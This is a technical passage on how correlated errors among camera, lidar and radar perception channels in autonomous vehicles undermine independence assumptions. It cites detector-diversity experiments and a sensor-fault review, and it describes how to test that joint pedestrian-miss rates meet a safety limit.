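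Nagao and Machida provide the most relevant test of model diversity because they used object detectors in a driving simulator, although they tested only one simulated town. One detector got 19.4% of objects wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections. Three different detectors all got the same object wrong in 6.8% of cases. If three detectors each had a 19.4% error rate and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in only 0.7% of cases.

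The choice of detectors mattered more than the number. Adding a detector from the same YOLO family reduced the joint errors of the first detector from 19.4% to 15.6%. Adding FCOS, which has a different architecture, reduced them to 7.8%. The best pair therefore outperforms a trio of poorly chosen detectors, a difference that counting components does not reveal. In earlier work on traffic signs, *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics* (Wen and Machida, 2023) also assessed three classifiers by how their errors differ.

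### Different views and different sensors

Giving each network a different view of the same object reduces shared errors more than changing the network does. Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and trained one network on each view. The average correlation between the networks' errors was 0.24. For five networks that all saw the same images of letters, the average error correlation was 0.67.

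Each digit network was wrong about 25% of the time, and all five were wrong together about 3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened 0.1% of the time. Diverse inputs cut the error rate to about an eighth of a single network's, but it was still some 30 times the rate expected from independent errors.

Even a correlation of 0.24 would be a serious problem for accurate channels. If two channels each miss 1% of pedestrians, then with that correlation they both miss the same pedestrian about 25 times as often as independent channels would. If each misses only 0.1%, the factor is about 240. The more accurate the channels are, the smaller their correlation must be for a calculation that assumes independence to be acceptable.

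Errors from camera, radar and lidar channels should be more independent than errors from five views of a digit, because the sensors rely on different physical effects. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not directly apply to such sensors. Moving a camera provides much less diversity than using different types of sensor. In Nagao and Machida's simulator, using three cameras up to 30 centimetres from the centre reduced joint errors from 19.4% to 13.3%. Using three different detectors on one camera reduced them further.

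Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed what can go wrong with the three types of sensor. Their examples show where the weaknesses differ and where they overlap:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Loses detail | Little effect | Little effect |
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range and measured points | Little effect |
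| Water, dirt or ice on the sensor | Blocks part of the view | Blocks the laser light | Weakens the signal |
| Heat | Can impair focusing | Can shift the calibration | Can shift the calibration |
| Very reflective surroundings | Glare | False points | False objects |

Sensor diversity helps most in darkness, because lidar and radar, unlike cameras, supply their own signal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, so a design meant to fail only when all three sensors fail may depend on radar alone. Slush from a winter road can cover all three sensors at once.

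Possenti and his co-authors list laser light from a lidar as a possible cause of permanent damage to a camera's pixels. If both sensors are on the same car, this could be a cascading failure under ISO 26262.

The review also covers "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact. For example, a lidar with an ageing laser might still detect pedestrians on a clear night but miss them in light fog. The weak laser is a fault under ISO 26262, and the fog is a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Engineers who analyse the two separately could conclude that neither is dangerous.

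Possenti and colleagues classify causes but don't measure how often those causes make all three channels miss a pedestrian, so their examples can't show how large the covariance is. The examples do show that it isn't safe to assume the covariance is zero just because the sensors differ. BMW's developers had the same problem when higher speeds shortened the detection distance of all three of their channels.

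Sensors also can't remove every source of difficulty. The van blocks any light or laser pulses that the man behind it would reflect towards the car. Even when a sensor picks up his head and shoulders, all three ML components may miss him because their labels share gaps, which dependent failure analysis can help to find.

### Showing enough independence for a stated use

A design can tolerate some dependence between its components' errors, as long as joint errors are rare enough for its use. In the earlier example, the car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and each of its three channels misses one in 100. If the channels' errors were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian one time in 1,000,000, so the limit allows ten times as many joint misses as independence predicts.

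Developers can test this by checking that the lidar and radar both miss at most one in 1,000 of the pedestrians whom the camera misses. In the difficulty example, where 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, they would both miss 73% of them. About 3,000 camera misses, with the lidar or radar detecting the pedestrian every time, would show with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. If the camera misses 1% of pedestrians, collecting that many misses takes about 300,000 pedestrians, in the same mix of conditions that the car will meet.

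Butler and Finelli argued that trying to prove a low correlation between the errors of redundant programs does not reduce the testing needed to show that the system is reliable. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that the same is true of two neural networks, even if the true correlation between their errors is zero.

The test also needs a separate record of where the pedestrians were, because comparing the channels doesn't reveal a pedestrian whom all three miss. People could label the recordings, but someone looking at a dark camera image may also overlook a pedestrian in a black coat. Labels that start from the networks' output are worse, because the labeller's judgement is no longer independent. Ghanem makes this point about human reviewers who have read the machine's output. Test tracks and simulators avoid the problem because the developers place the pedestrians themselves.

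A list of shared causes can help developers choose tests. Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded sensor data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. Developers could add fog or dirt to the camera, lidar and radar recordings of the same scene and count how often all the channels miss a pedestrian. Artificial fog may not affect a network as real fog does, so this test is better for finding shared weaknesses than for estimating how often they cause errors.

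Developers can also reduce the joint miss rate by keeping the car out of difficult conditions. In the difficulty example, three networks miss 0.73% of pedestrians together, almost entirely because of the hard 1%. If the car could avoid 99% of the hard encounters, the joint miss rate would fall to about 7 in 100,000 without a fourth channel. That is still above the limit of one in 100,000, which the car could meet only by avoiding about 99.9% of the hard encounters. This may be possible if the difficulty comes from fog, which a car can recognise before it encounters a pedestrian, but not if it comes from people standing behind parked vans.
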